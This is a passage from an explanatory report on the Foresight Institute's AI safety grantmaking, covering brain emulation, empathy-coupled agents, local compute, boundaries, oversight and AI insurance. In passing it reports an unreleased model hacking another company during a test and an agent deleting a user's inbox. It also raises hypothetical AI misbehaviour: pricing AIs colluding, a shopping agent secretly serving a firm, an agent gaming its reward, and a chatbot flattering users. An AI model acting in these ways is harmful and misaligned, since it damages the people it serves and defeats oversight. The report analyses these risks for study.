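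This is probably the easiest of these ideas to test soon. But brain recordings include activity from people who lie or hate as well as people who help, so making a model more like a brain doesn't by itself make it good. Researchers would still have to decide which human traits to encourage.

### How emulation would work, and what it costs

Scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it. The process has four main steps:

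1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain chemically to hold its structure in place, then cut it up.
2. **Image.** Microscopes photograph the tissue finely enough to show synapses, the connections between neurons. Electron microscopes can do this with slices about 30 nanometres thick. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to around twenty times its size with a polymer like the one in nappies, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses.
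3. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome.
4. **Simulate.** A computer runs equations for every neuron and passes signals between them along the connectome.

The estimates below come mainly from an essay by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* and a 2026 LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The essay includes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust for mapping a mouse brain. The memo's figures are rough, and Claude wrote most of its cost appendices.

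| Step | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and prepare | About 750 hours of handling | About 1.8 million hours of handling |
| Image | $200–300 million | About $4 billion with improved expansion microscopy; about $100 billion with electron microscopes |
| Trace | $7–21 billion | About 300 billion hours of corrections |
| Simulate | About 20 AI chips, or $40 an hour | About 20,000 AI chips, or $40,000 an hour |

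The handling times assume an hour and a half per cubic millimetre, and the simulation costs assume a chip rents for $2 an hour.

Tracing looks hopeless for a human brain at present, but it is improving faster than any other step. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger, and correcting the tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts this manual work about 80-fold. If the cost fell as much, it would be $12.50 per neuron, close to the $10 at which Schons thinks a mouse connectome becomes affordable. A human connectome on the same total budget would have to cost about one cent per neuron.

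Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The Wellcome Trust had expected it to take up to 17 years.

A connectome isn't enough to emulate a brain, because it is like a circuit diagram that leaves out how strong the components are. To fill in those values, researchers need recordings from living brains, and such recordings are scarce. According to Schons, the best recording of individual neurons across a whole adult animal covers about half of the worm's 300 neurons for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can record about a million of 70 million neurons.

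Learning is even harder to emulate, because a brain constantly changes its own connections. Most current models leave these changes out. An emulation that couldn't form new memories might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't do a week of safety research.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest brain simulation so far, with 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. It is less impressive than its size suggests because they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. It also ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours.

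A fruit fly model from Berkeley, published the same year, is better evidence that emulation can work. It used the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons and reproduced how the fly's brain responds to sugar. However, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model couldn't fly or learn.

### The 2024 workshop

About sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders attended the workshop in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024. Foresight published the report that September. Duettmann chaired the meeting with Anders Sandberg, who had co-written the field's original roadmap in 2008. Sandberg advised supporters to treat critics as a source of feedback and to develop clearer measures of success.

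Participants compared four routes to safer AI and estimated what each would take. "Prosocial AI" means systems with built-in equivalents of traits such as empathy.

| Route | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full human emulation | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Lo-fi emulation | $20 million for a mouse; $1–2 billion for a human | 4 years for a mouse; 7 for a human |
| Brain-computer interfaces | More than $1 billion | More than 5 years |
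| Prosocial AI | $1 million for initial work | 3 years |

Rao calls these ballpark figures, and some of them conflict. The working group on lo-fi emulation thought a comprehensive human model could take 20 years, while the group on full emulation expected human brain data in 5–15 years. The workshop's estimates therefore give little support to the idea that lo-fi emulation will come sooner, at least for humans.

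Three grantees presented their work, including Catalin Mitelut and Roman Bauer. Mitelut was recording the behaviour and brain activity of rodents to build low-fidelity models, and wanted to develop a kind of Turing test for whether a model is a good copy of an animal. Bauer was simulating how a brain grows from a single cell, which might reproduce a mature brain without mapping one.

Logan Collins proposed combining expansion microscopy with X-rays. Collins was starting with small tissue samples, but hoped the method could image a whole human brain in a year of continuous work, using a purpose-built X-ray facility costing only $10–20 million. That would remove most of the imaging cost, but not the need for tracing.

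Foresight also announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain, and proposed a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize. Its brain emulation endowment held about $2 million at the end of that year, so Foresight would have needed far more from donors.

### What the grants produced

The clearest output is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. On the project's web page, Schons names Foresight as one of three funders. The report is 175 pages long and comes with 24 open datasets and a calculator for estimating the cost of an emulation project. It gives researchers figures to check and dispute, which a field with fewer than 500 dedicated people badly needed.

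Foresight lists Schons under Eon Systems, a brain emulation company. Philip Shiu, another of the report's five authors, owns shares in Eon, according to the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. People with a stake in the field may be too optimistic about it, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

The project, which the programme helped fund, also weakened the case for the programme. Schons became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the dangers of AI, but is now "less certain" that it would help, because AI is developing so quickly, and stresses emulation's value for neuroscience and medicine.

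Richie Kohman, also of Eon Systems, received a grant to develop a standard way of preparing whole mammalian brains for imaging with light. Preparation matters because a mistake could ruin a brain that researchers can scan only once. The Foresight Institute's announcement described the aim but no results.

Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota and Ed Boyden of MIT are trying to make living brain tissue more transparent. Cell membranes and the fluid around them bend light by different amounts, so light scatters and deeper cells look blurred. Kortshagen and Boyden plan to add silicon nanoparticles that reduce the difference. Boyden's group has roughly doubled the brightness of fluorescent cells in living mice with reagents of this kind.

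This addresses the shortage of recordings, which is probably a more serious obstacle than the wiring. But *In Vivo Optical Clearing of Mammalian Brain* (Talei Franzesi, Gupta et al., 2024), which Kortshagen and Boyden co-wrote, described the approach about six months before Foresight announced the grant, so the paper is better seen as the basis for the grant than as its result. The Transmitter's *New tissue-clearing techniques let microscopes peer deeper into living brains* reports that a Japanese group independently found another compound that works in living brains, so the field would probably have advanced without Foresight.

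PK Douglas's grant was for a computing model based on canonical microcircuits, small patterns of wiring that recur across the brain's cortex. An AI built this way might be easier to understand using what neuroscientists already know. Foresight describes only the project's aims.

Leonardo Christov-Moore of the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies was in the workshop's prosocial AI group. The Foresight Institute lists Christov-Moore as a past grantee but doesn't describe the project. The closest published results come from a different grant to Kingson Man, who had co-written a 2023 paper on artificial empathy with Christov-Moore.

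*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) credits Man's grant. Yoshida and Man simulated two agents that need food, only one of which, the possessor, can get it. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless it eats.

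The agent learns to reduce a measure of discomfort, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. Passing food therefore raises the possessor's expected discomfort by about 0.3, because its energy may drop. If only its own discomfort counts, it gains nothing by sharing. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's discomfort to the possessor's own. Feeding a hungry partner now reduced the total by about 1.5, five times the expected increase from giving up the food.

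Without this added term, the possessor rarely shared food even when it could see the partner's hunger, so understanding another's needs is evidently not enough to make an agent help. With the term, it shared often enough to sustain both agents. When it could also see the partner's state, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

The result follows almost directly from the rewards, so it doesn't show that empathy emerges on its own. In a later version, described in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the possessor learns how its own states correspond to its expressions, and uses this to infer the partner's state from the partner's expression. This depends on the two agents being built alike, which a person and an AI are not. A cleverer agent might also learn to change the partner's expression instead of feeding the partner.

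Foresight has also funded work on self-other overlap, which means making a model represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive less. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes one method, which penalises differences between the model's internal activity when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else. Training three models five times each took only about 65 minutes. It isn't clear whether Foresight's grant paid for this paper.

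The grants fit Foresight's stated priorities only loosely. On its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* page, Foresight says it prefers practical approaches such as lo-fi emulation to costly long-term research. But Kohman's and Kortshagen's projects both support long-term brain mapping, and of the projects described here, only Mitelut's is clearly about lo-fi emulation.

### Will emulation arrive in time?

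Schons's optimistic estimate is about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. The human version could easily take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the report with Schons, so its forecast isn't independent. The workshop was premised on AGI arriving in 5–20 years, and 5–10 is likely according to the LessWrong memo. On any of these forecasts, AGI would probably arrive before a human brain emulation.

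AI will probably speed up brain research too, especially tracing, as supporters can point out. But neurons still take months to grow for experiments, and tissue takes weeks to prepare. The memo estimates that even after AGI, a human emulation would take at least six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year.

Emulations would also be expensive workers. Running one would cost $40,000 an hour, and it would think at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000–40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

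A better reply is that governments might pause AI development, which would give emulation time to catch up. The memo assigns about a 1% chance to a world where such a pause happens and emulations would be useful. It then estimates how much $100 million spent now would help in that world, assuming the money brings emulation forward by 0.3 months.

Suppose an emulation takes 12 months to build and the pause has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month. The pause then has about a 37% chance of lasting the full 12 months and, if it does, a 2.5% chance of collapsing in the following 0.3 months. The earlier arrival matters only if both happen, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. This is the most favourable case, because the delay wouldn't matter if the pause were much more stable, and emulation would be too late anyway if it were much less stable.

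These numbers are close to guesses, but they offer a reasonable defence of Foresight's small grants. In the memo's estimate, $10 million buys half as much speed-up as $100 million, because the first projects in a tiny field matter most. That makes a few modest grants much easier to justify than a billion-dollar programme.

### Could brain research speed up AGI?

If researchers work out how the brain learns so efficiently, AI companies can use that knowledge too. Participants at the 2024 workshop listed faster development of unaligned AGI as a risk of brain-like AI. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill*, Bain, McCay and Singh similarly suggest that neurotechnology will produce more data and better brain models, which AI researchers could build on. This objection applies most to projects like Douglas's, because they aim to turn knowledge of the brain directly into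 computing methods.

The memo responds that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI progress, and estimates that $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This is reassuring but slightly awkward for Foresight, because AI developers who have little use for brain research may also ignore what it teaches about safety. For Foresight, the best projects would help with safety more than with capability, for example by producing a test for empathy.

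### What could happen to a copied mind

An emulation might differ from the original by accident. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme can affect how someone thinks. Small errors in an emulated brain's learning rules could have similar effects. The memo warns that uploading a trustworthy person might produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

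Other people could also change it deliberately. Workshop participants saw it as a benefit that lo-fi minds would be easy to modify, but an owner could remove a mind's objections to cruel work and then run thousands of copies. Avramidou warned that the values of emulations could drift through selection even without editing. If one emulation agrees to double its copies every month and another refuses to be copied, the first will outnumber the second by 1,024 to 1 after ten months.

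This is a particular problem for Foresight because its standard for dealings between minds is that each accepts them freely, and an emulation that somebody else can pause, copy or delete cannot do that. The workshop's table of benefits also includes emulations that could act as singletons and compete with AGI. Foresight has argued since 2017 that even a well-meaning singleton is dangerous, and that argument would apply to a human singleton too.

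Avramidou proposes countering drift by shaping the emulations' surroundings so that they benefit from cooperating with people. This is close to the approach of *Gaming the Future* and has the same weakness, since somebody has to maintain those surroundings against minds that may become more capable than their overseers.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, combining data from many brains, which would at least avoid stealing anyone's identity. But nobody would know such a mind from its earlier life, so there would be less reason to trust it. Secure enclaves like those OpenMined uses could in principle stop a computer's owner from reading or editing an emulation, but they couldn't stop the owner from switching it off.

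## 2026: research hubs, local compute and a new call for proposals

Until 2026 Foresight mostly sent researchers money and let them work wherever they were. It now also offers them offices and computers at two research hubs, called Nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight announced the Nodes in a November 2025 newsletter, *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, presenting them as a response to the concentration of AI hardware, talent and decision-making in a few places.

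### Working at a Node

People can apply for a grant, office space or computing time, in any combination. The Foresight Institute provides the space and computing free, even to people without a grant. Both Nodes opened on 1 April 2026, according to *A Node Manager's Diary* by Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node. The computing seems to have taken longer to set up than the offices. *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, the institute's invitation to the launch party, mentions a local computing system still under construction and a vacancy for someone to manage it. No figures can be found on how much computing power either Node has.

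Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will work at a Node in person, regularly or for shorter periods. It wrote in September 2026 that it would consider requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. About 40% of its grant money went abroad in 2024, and the new preference would be hard to meet for an Australian project like Mileva's study of AI security incidents. Foresight hopes that other groups will eventually run independent Nodes elsewhere. It says the first of these partner hubs is in Cape Town, in collaboration with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

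Royes's diary shows what Foresight hopes to gain from having people in one place. Two researchers from Ocean Protocol stopped by the Berlin Node one day and joined the group for lunch. By the end of the meal, the group was discussing whether to bring one of their brain-recording devices to Foresight's July workshop. The Node also has a weekly residents' day, and a local AI safety group works next door. The diary covers only the first two months, and Royes is paid to make the Node succeed, so it is better evidence that the Node is busy than that it improves research.

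Foresight also requires projects to use AI for much of their work. It wants projects that would have been too slow, expensive or difficult without AI, not existing research with some AI added. It wants teams to spend money on computing and automation instead of large staffs. Schneider and Schramm's forecasting experiment would easily meet the AI requirement, but Tramèr's threat models might not, because they depend mostly on a few experts thinking carefully about attackers.

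Foresight also tightened its open-source condition during 2026. At first it preferred open-source projects unless there was a specific reason against it, but its autumn call required grantees to publish their code, data and outputs, with no stated exceptions. This should make the results easier for outsiders to check than those of earlier grants. The rule suits security research less well, because criminals could also use a published program that finds flaws in hospital software.

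### A smaller budget for more fields

In mid-2026 the Foresight Institute put its total funding at around $3 million a year. A year earlier, its *New $5M RFPs, tickets for Vision Weekend* had given the figure as $5 million. The $3 million includes longevity and nanotechnology, which in 2025 had separate grants of around $10,000 each, so the money for AI safety has fallen by more than the 40% difference between the totals.

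Foresight hasn't explained the difference. Its November 2025 newsletter lists "important grant updates", but none of them concerns the budget. Some of the money may now go on rent, staff and hardware. Foresight may also never have had $5 million to give, since it paid out less than $2 million in each of 2023 and 2024. If so, $3 million could be an increase in actual payments.

Protocol Labs, Gigafund, 100 Plus Capital and private donors fund the Nodes. By late November 2026, Foresight's description of the programme no longer included an annual total, so the $3 million figure may also be out of date.

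### The Berlin workshop and the technology map

The July workshop in Berlin was on "secure and sovereign AI", and Foresight planned for about 80 participants. Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* lists three subjects: using AI to defend computer systems, keeping data private, and getting many AIs to cooperate. Duettmann gave a talk called "Sovereign Compute Starts at Home". Pascal Berrang spoke about using zero-knowledge proofs to verify that an AI has particular safety properties, and Evan Harris spoke about AI-scale attacks on the trust that open-source software depends on.

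As in earlier years, participants formed working groups and voted for the best project, this time for a $10,000 prize. They could also stay in Berlin for a few weeks afterwards to keep building, which might help with the old problem that few workshop proposals led to anything. No winner or list of proposals can be found. Discussions were under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat ideas but not to reveal who had them. Foresight could still publish a summary under that rule, and it published useful ones in 2023 and 2024.

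Newcomers to these subjects can start with a map that Foresight launched in 2025. *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI* explains how it works. The map starts from five goals:

- a cooperative ecosystem of AIs
- collaboration that keeps data private
- secure and robust AI
- transparent and verifiable AI
- aligned AI agents

Each goal branches into the technologies it requires, the problems holding them back, and then possible solutions. Under private collaboration, for example, the map includes federated learning and secure multi-party computation. One of the listed problems is that agents learning together can become selfish, or keep changing their behaviour without settling into stable cooperation. The map also shows who is working on what, and a chatbot answers questions about it. Linda Petrini built the map with money from the Future of Life Institute.

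A reader on LessWrong asked what would stop someone from building an AGI outside this system. Doing so seems to require keeping every private group from getting enough chips, and the number needed keeps falling as methods improve. Someone put the question to the map's chatbot, which replied that no known scheme could reliably prevent this and that a determined group could secretly reach AGI first. Another commenter suggested that the chatbot was just being agreeable. Even so, its answer is hard to dispute, and the map of cooperative technologies doesn't help much with groups that won't take part.

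*Foresight Tech Trees*, the project's own listing, marks the map as completed. This is a weakness in such a fast-changing field, because a funder relying on an old list of who is working on what may pay for something that already exists.

### The call for proposals and local compute

Foresight's largest statement of priorities in 2026 was a call for proposals that closed on 31 October. It has three layers: computing hardware that people own, coordination and accountability, and science led by AI. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Applicants could let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which might add its own money.

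Reviews take about three months, so decisions are due around the end of January 2027. No awards from this call are known as of early December. When Foresight announced the Nodes, it promised answers in about eight weeks, and the longer wait is a poor fit with its criterion that projects must be feasible before AGI arrives. Foresight has also added Mark Miller to its list of past grantees without describing the project. Miller co-wrote *Gaming the Future* and has been a Foresight research fellow, so Foresight should explain how it chose this grant.

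The first layer covers local compute, which is AI hardware that its users physically own and control. According to Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute*, five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. People who rent from them risk exposing their data, paying steeply rising prices, or losing access if a company or government diverts the chips to other uses. Foresight expects AI to become so important to work and thought that people without computing power will have little influence over the future.

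It calls for a small cluster of AI computers that an ordinary person could set up at home, software to run it without expert knowledge, and a business case for selling such clusters widely. It also calls for an explanation of how the hardware could pay for itself, for example by selling idle time. A machine that costs $8,000, lasts four years and uses $1,000 of electricity a year would cost $250 a month to own. To break even, someone who would otherwise spend $100 a month on renting computing power would have to earn another $150 a month from other users, in competition with data centres that buy power and chips in bulk.

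Selling idle time also brings back the problem local compute is supposed to solve, because the customer's data is on a stranger's computer, and the stranger may be less careful than a large company. Secure enclaves like those OpenMined uses could protect the data, but they would make a home cluster more complicated.

Home clusters are also very small compared with what it takes to develop AI. Ai2's *OMAI compute now live* (2026) describes a $152 million project by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA to provide open AI infrastructure for science. Foresight's annual grant budget is about 2% of that. A home cluster can run a model that somebody else has trained and released, so its owner gains privacy and dependable access but still relies on companies to keep releasing good models. Foresight concedes that open computing can be dangerous in some ways, and disagreement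 over those dangers divides it from much of the AI safety field.

### Agreeing on boundaries

The second layer is about what these people and AIs do with their computing power. In *II. Coordination and accountability*, the Foresight Institute asks for ways to align highly capable AI without one central authority, such as agents that monitor one another and checks that no single party controls. It also asks for tools that help large groups deliberate and decide, a subject it had explored at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a summary of that workshop, mentions a Japanese political party, Team Mirai, that turns citizens' conversations with an AI chatbot into law.

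Foresight suggests basing such systems on an idea from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which agents agree on which boundaries to respect. The more obvious way to serve many parties, merging their preferences into one overall goal, requires learning what everyone wants, which they may lie about, and comparing satisfaction between very different minds.

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Critch thinks boundaries can fill a gap in the mathematics of bargaining, which usually assumes that each side has a fixed fallback, the result it gets if talks fail.

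Suppose two AI agents can earn $100 by pooling their data, and each could earn $20 alone. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard theory, they choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each could earn alone. Here each agent gets $50, for a product of 30 × 30 = 900. But if the first agent sabotages the second's computers before the talks, the second can earn nothing alone. The first agent then gets $60 and the second $40, for a product of 40 × 40 = 1,600, so the sabotage gains the first agent $10.

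If sabotage costs $5, the agents end up with the following amounts (the first agent's is given first):

| | Second agent keeps out | Second agent sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| First agent keeps out | $50, $50 | $40, $55 |
| First agent sabotages | $55, $40 | $45, $45 |

Each agent does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and get $45 instead of $50. If neither could break into the other's computers, the fallbacks would stay at $20 and the problem would disappear. The mathematician John Nash, who devised the bargaining solution in 1950, wrote three years later about the difficulty that arises when fallbacks can shift.

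Critch suggests three places to look for a protected fallback. There may be a physical barrier strong enough to retreat behind. If not, a social convention may protect the fallback, such as the agreement that what people do at home is their own business. If neither exists, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on. This last protection is the weakest, because an agent that knows it is stronger has little reason to care what it would have agreed to without knowing that.

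Foresight adds that boundaries could work as Schelling points, like the rivers that become borders in *Gaming the Future*. This is plausible because an outsider can often see a boundary without knowing what is behind it, as a burglar can find a family's front door without knowing what the family values. Object capabilities are a natural way to build such boundaries in software, since an agent without a reference to another's files can't access them.

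In response to Critch's post, Jan Kulveit pointed out that biologists and neuroscientists had long studied how living systems maintain boundaries. Critch agreed but said that economics and game theory had mostly ignored this work. Vladimir Nesov thought that a failed bargain might lead to another with tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and so on towards open conflict. In that case, boundaries would slow an escalation but not necessarily stop it.

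Others discussed bargains in which one side pays the other. John Wentworth noted that such a method works if the stakes are small enough that each extra dollar is worth about the same. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this fails in the cases that matter most, such as superintelligences dividing up the resources of space.

The proposal also leaves open where the boundaries should be. Factory smoke crosses property lines, so people still have to negotiate how much is acceptable. It is even less clear what boundary an AI agent has if a company owns its weights and can copy or delete it. Like the Pareto standard, respect for boundaries also favours whoever already has the most. The idea is promising for dealings between agents of roughly similar power with clearly separate property, and Foresight is sensible to request proposals that test it. It had already paid for Lakin's workshop on the mathematics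 of boundaries in 2024.

### When people should stay in control

The Foresight Institute thinks human control over AI is worth keeping in three cases: if it improves the results, if it matters for its own sake (because someone has to be responsible, for example), or if giving it up would be irreversible. In other cases, insisting on control may waste what AI has to offer, and can produce what the institute calls "oversight theatre", where a person appears to be in charge but isn't.

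For example, a clerk who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. To test whether the clerk is really checking them, a company could secretly plant 50 bad decisions and count how many the clerk rejects. Foresight wants tools that detect and fix oversight that is only nominal, and rules for when people should defer to AI.

The first case is the easiest to study because researchers can compare results with and without a person involved. Irreversible cases are harder because nobody can run the experiment and then take control back. A funder that relied on measurement alone would therefore learn least about the cases that are most important for AI risk.

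### Insurance as oversight

The third part of the coordination layer deals with the companies that build AI. In summer 2026, Foresight writes, an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test, and nobody was required to file an incident report. The US Department of Commerce also put export controls on two models with little notice, and researchers lost access overnight. Foresight would like a middle ground between self-regulation and abrupt government intervention, and suggests insurance.

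An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to inspect its customers and reward caution. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $1 million a year. If the company could halve the risk by spending $300,000 a year to isolate its tests better, its premium would fall by $500,000. It would save $200,000 a year, which gives it a reason to be safer even if no regulator requires it.

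This works only if the company would otherwise have to pay for the damage, since a company has little reason to insure against losses that others bear. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* therefore recommends strict liability for some AI harms, meaning that a company pays even if it wasn't careless. It also recommends making insurance compulsory for certain uses. Foresight's idea thus depends on legislators and courts.

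*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 90% of insurers' existing exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies that were never meant to cover them, as Mark Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Foresight recommends the report to applicants. It argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates on such things as incident data, safety standards, pricing and monitoring. AIUC, the company behind the report, sells certification and insurance for AI agents, and the co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company and the co-authors know the subject well, but they also have an interest in private firms doing the checking.

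The risk is hard to price. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence lab. Agents keep limited records and may act differently the next time, so it was hard to reconstruct what happened and why. Farlow and Sadhani had a related problem in their study for Foresight when they tried to estimate how often attacks on AI systems occur.

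Insurers also depend on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Imagine 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, its bill will exceed $25 million less than once in ten thousand years. But if all the customers use the same AI model and would all be hit by the same flaw, there is a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion bill. The average is the same, but the insurer needs forty times as much money in reserve.

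On open networks, an agent can easily discard a bad reputation by getting a new identity. To make agents trustworthy to strangers, *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes a decentralised mechanism for insuring the agents themselves. This is close to the hope expressed in *Gaming the Future*, although somebody still has to judge claims about what an agent did.

### Losses too large for any insurer

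Foresight acknowledges that the worst harm from AI could far exceed what any insurer could pay. If a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a twentieth of what the risk would justify.

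Foresight invites work on several remedies, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses some of the same ones:

- **A developers' mutual.** AI companies would pool money to cover one another's losses, so each would have a reason to check that its rivals were careful. They might have to show one another their secrets, and even a $50 billion pool would cover only 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors lend money at a high interest rate and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The rate would serve as a public estimate of the danger. A bond against hurricanes can refer to wind speed, but it's much harder to write a definition of losing control of an AI that nobody could dispute.
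- **A government backstop.** The state would pay for losses above a limit. Unless it charged for this, companies would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.
- **Liability for near-misses.** Companies would pay for dangerous events that happened to end well.

The last seems the most promising, because it makes companies pay before the disaster. If there are about 100 near-misses for every catastrophe, the company above would have roughly a 10% chance of a near-miss each year. Charging it $100 billion for each near-miss would cost it $10 billion a year on average, which matches the expected harm, and it could pay.

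However, nobody knows the real ratio, and a company facing a $100 billion charge would try hard to hide a near-miss. Foresight also wants companies to report incidents more openly, so a workable scheme would need a much larger penalty for concealment, or inspectors who don't depend on the company's word. Secure enclaves might let such inspectors examine a model without learning trade secrets. Insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so in that case it helps only by encouraging precautions beforehand.

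The call offers its smaller grants for human empowerment and insurance. That may be reasonable, since $30,000 could pay for a pricing model or a reporting scheme, and Foresight could not afford a grant large enough to enable an insurer to cover a catastrophe.

### Science led by AI

The third layer returns to Foresight's older interests. Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* calls for projects in three fields, including brain emulation and longevity. For brain emulation, Foresight wants cheaper imaging and tracing, and tests of whether lo-fi emulation works. For longevity, it wants ways to replace old tissue with young, perhaps including parts of the brain, and to put organs or whole people into reversible stasis until medicine improves. The aim is to help people alive now reach a future in which AI has made ageing easier to treat.

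Much of this has little to do with making AI safe. Earlier in 2026, Foresight said its AI safety criteria didn't apply to longevity and nanotechnology. The new call lists reducing existential risk from AI as a criterion without that exemption, so Foresight would formally have to judge a method for freezing kidneys by how much it reduces that risk. It presumably won't, but applicants can't tell which criteria it will use instead.

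The remaining field is automated nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute writes that, forty years after Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, AI can do the design work but the machines needed for building lag behind. It thinks nanotechnology draws on too many disciplines for universities and is too far from a product for investors, which leaves a gap that small grants could help fill. It asks for AI tools that design and simulate working nanomachines, demonstrations of actual assembly steps, and defences against misuse.

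A good design tool would also speed the development of the molecular weapons that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann warned about in 2017, and the call's open-source rule would let anyone download the tool.

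## How the decentralised approach differs from mainstream alignment organisations

Most organisations that fund or carry out AI safety research want powerful AI systems to do what people intend. Foresight wants this too, but it also worries that only a few people might control the systems, even if the systems obey them. The approaches differ over which danger to tackle first, what needs aligning, who should own the computers and what to fund. They also overlap, and some of Foresight's grantees work at mainstream alignment organisations.

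### Which danger comes first

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the field's largest funders, singled out the risk of misaligned AI systems in its 2025 call for technical research. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by a grantmaker, argues that an unaligned, ruthless superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if alignment theory were anywhere near its current level. The grantmaker therefore supports only projects that might delay or avert such a catastrophe.

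In its 2026 call, the Foresight Institute warns that AI could produce capabilities that destroy civilisation, and that computing power, talent and decisions could end up in too few hands. It doesn't rank these dangers, but in practice it looks for answers to the first that don't make the second worse.

Forethought, a research organisation with offices in Oxford, shares Foresight's concern about power. It has offered money and advice to people working against extreme power concentration and AI-enabled coups, according to its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*.

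An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose that with AI in many hands, there is a 20% chance that a misaligned system kills everyone and a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship. Suppose also that one careful central authority would cut the first risk by 10 points, to 10%, but raise the second by 15 points, to 20%. Someone should then prefer the central authority only if they think a permanent dictatorship is less than two-thirds as bad as extinction.

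People can therefore agree on every probability and still want opposite policies, though they usually disagree about the probabilities too. Foresight doubts that centralisation makes misalignment much less dangerous, because centralising removes the other AI systems that could contain a misaligned one, while many alignment researchers are not convinced that those systems could contain it.

### Aligning one system, or the dealings between many

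The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund financed by governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes alignment research as work on making AI follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. This definition mostly concerns the relationship between an AI system and the people responsible for it.

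One of Foresight's grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue a hidden agenda. As in Foresight's own approach, one AI checks another, but Foresight wants checks that no single party controls, while LawZero's two components are designed by a single developer and share a common purpose.

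The Foresight Institute argues that concentrating alignment and oversight in one institution or model creates new risks, though it concedes that distributed systems fail in complicated ways too. It also applies the idea of alignment to the companies that build AI. A company under pressure to release a model before its rivals may cut short the tests its safety researchers asked for, and better training methods won't prevent this.

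Each approach can miss problems that the other addresses. Suppose two delivery firms each have an AI that sets prices and does exactly what its owner wants. Both AIs learn that undercutting the other starts a price war, so they raise prices in step. Someone who studied either AI alone would find it perfectly aligned, but the customers of both firms are worse off. Well-designed market rules, however, won't help a customer whose own shopping agent secretly works for one of the firms. Foresight's approach needs agents that are faithful to the people they represent, so it depends on alignment research that its own grants generally exclude.

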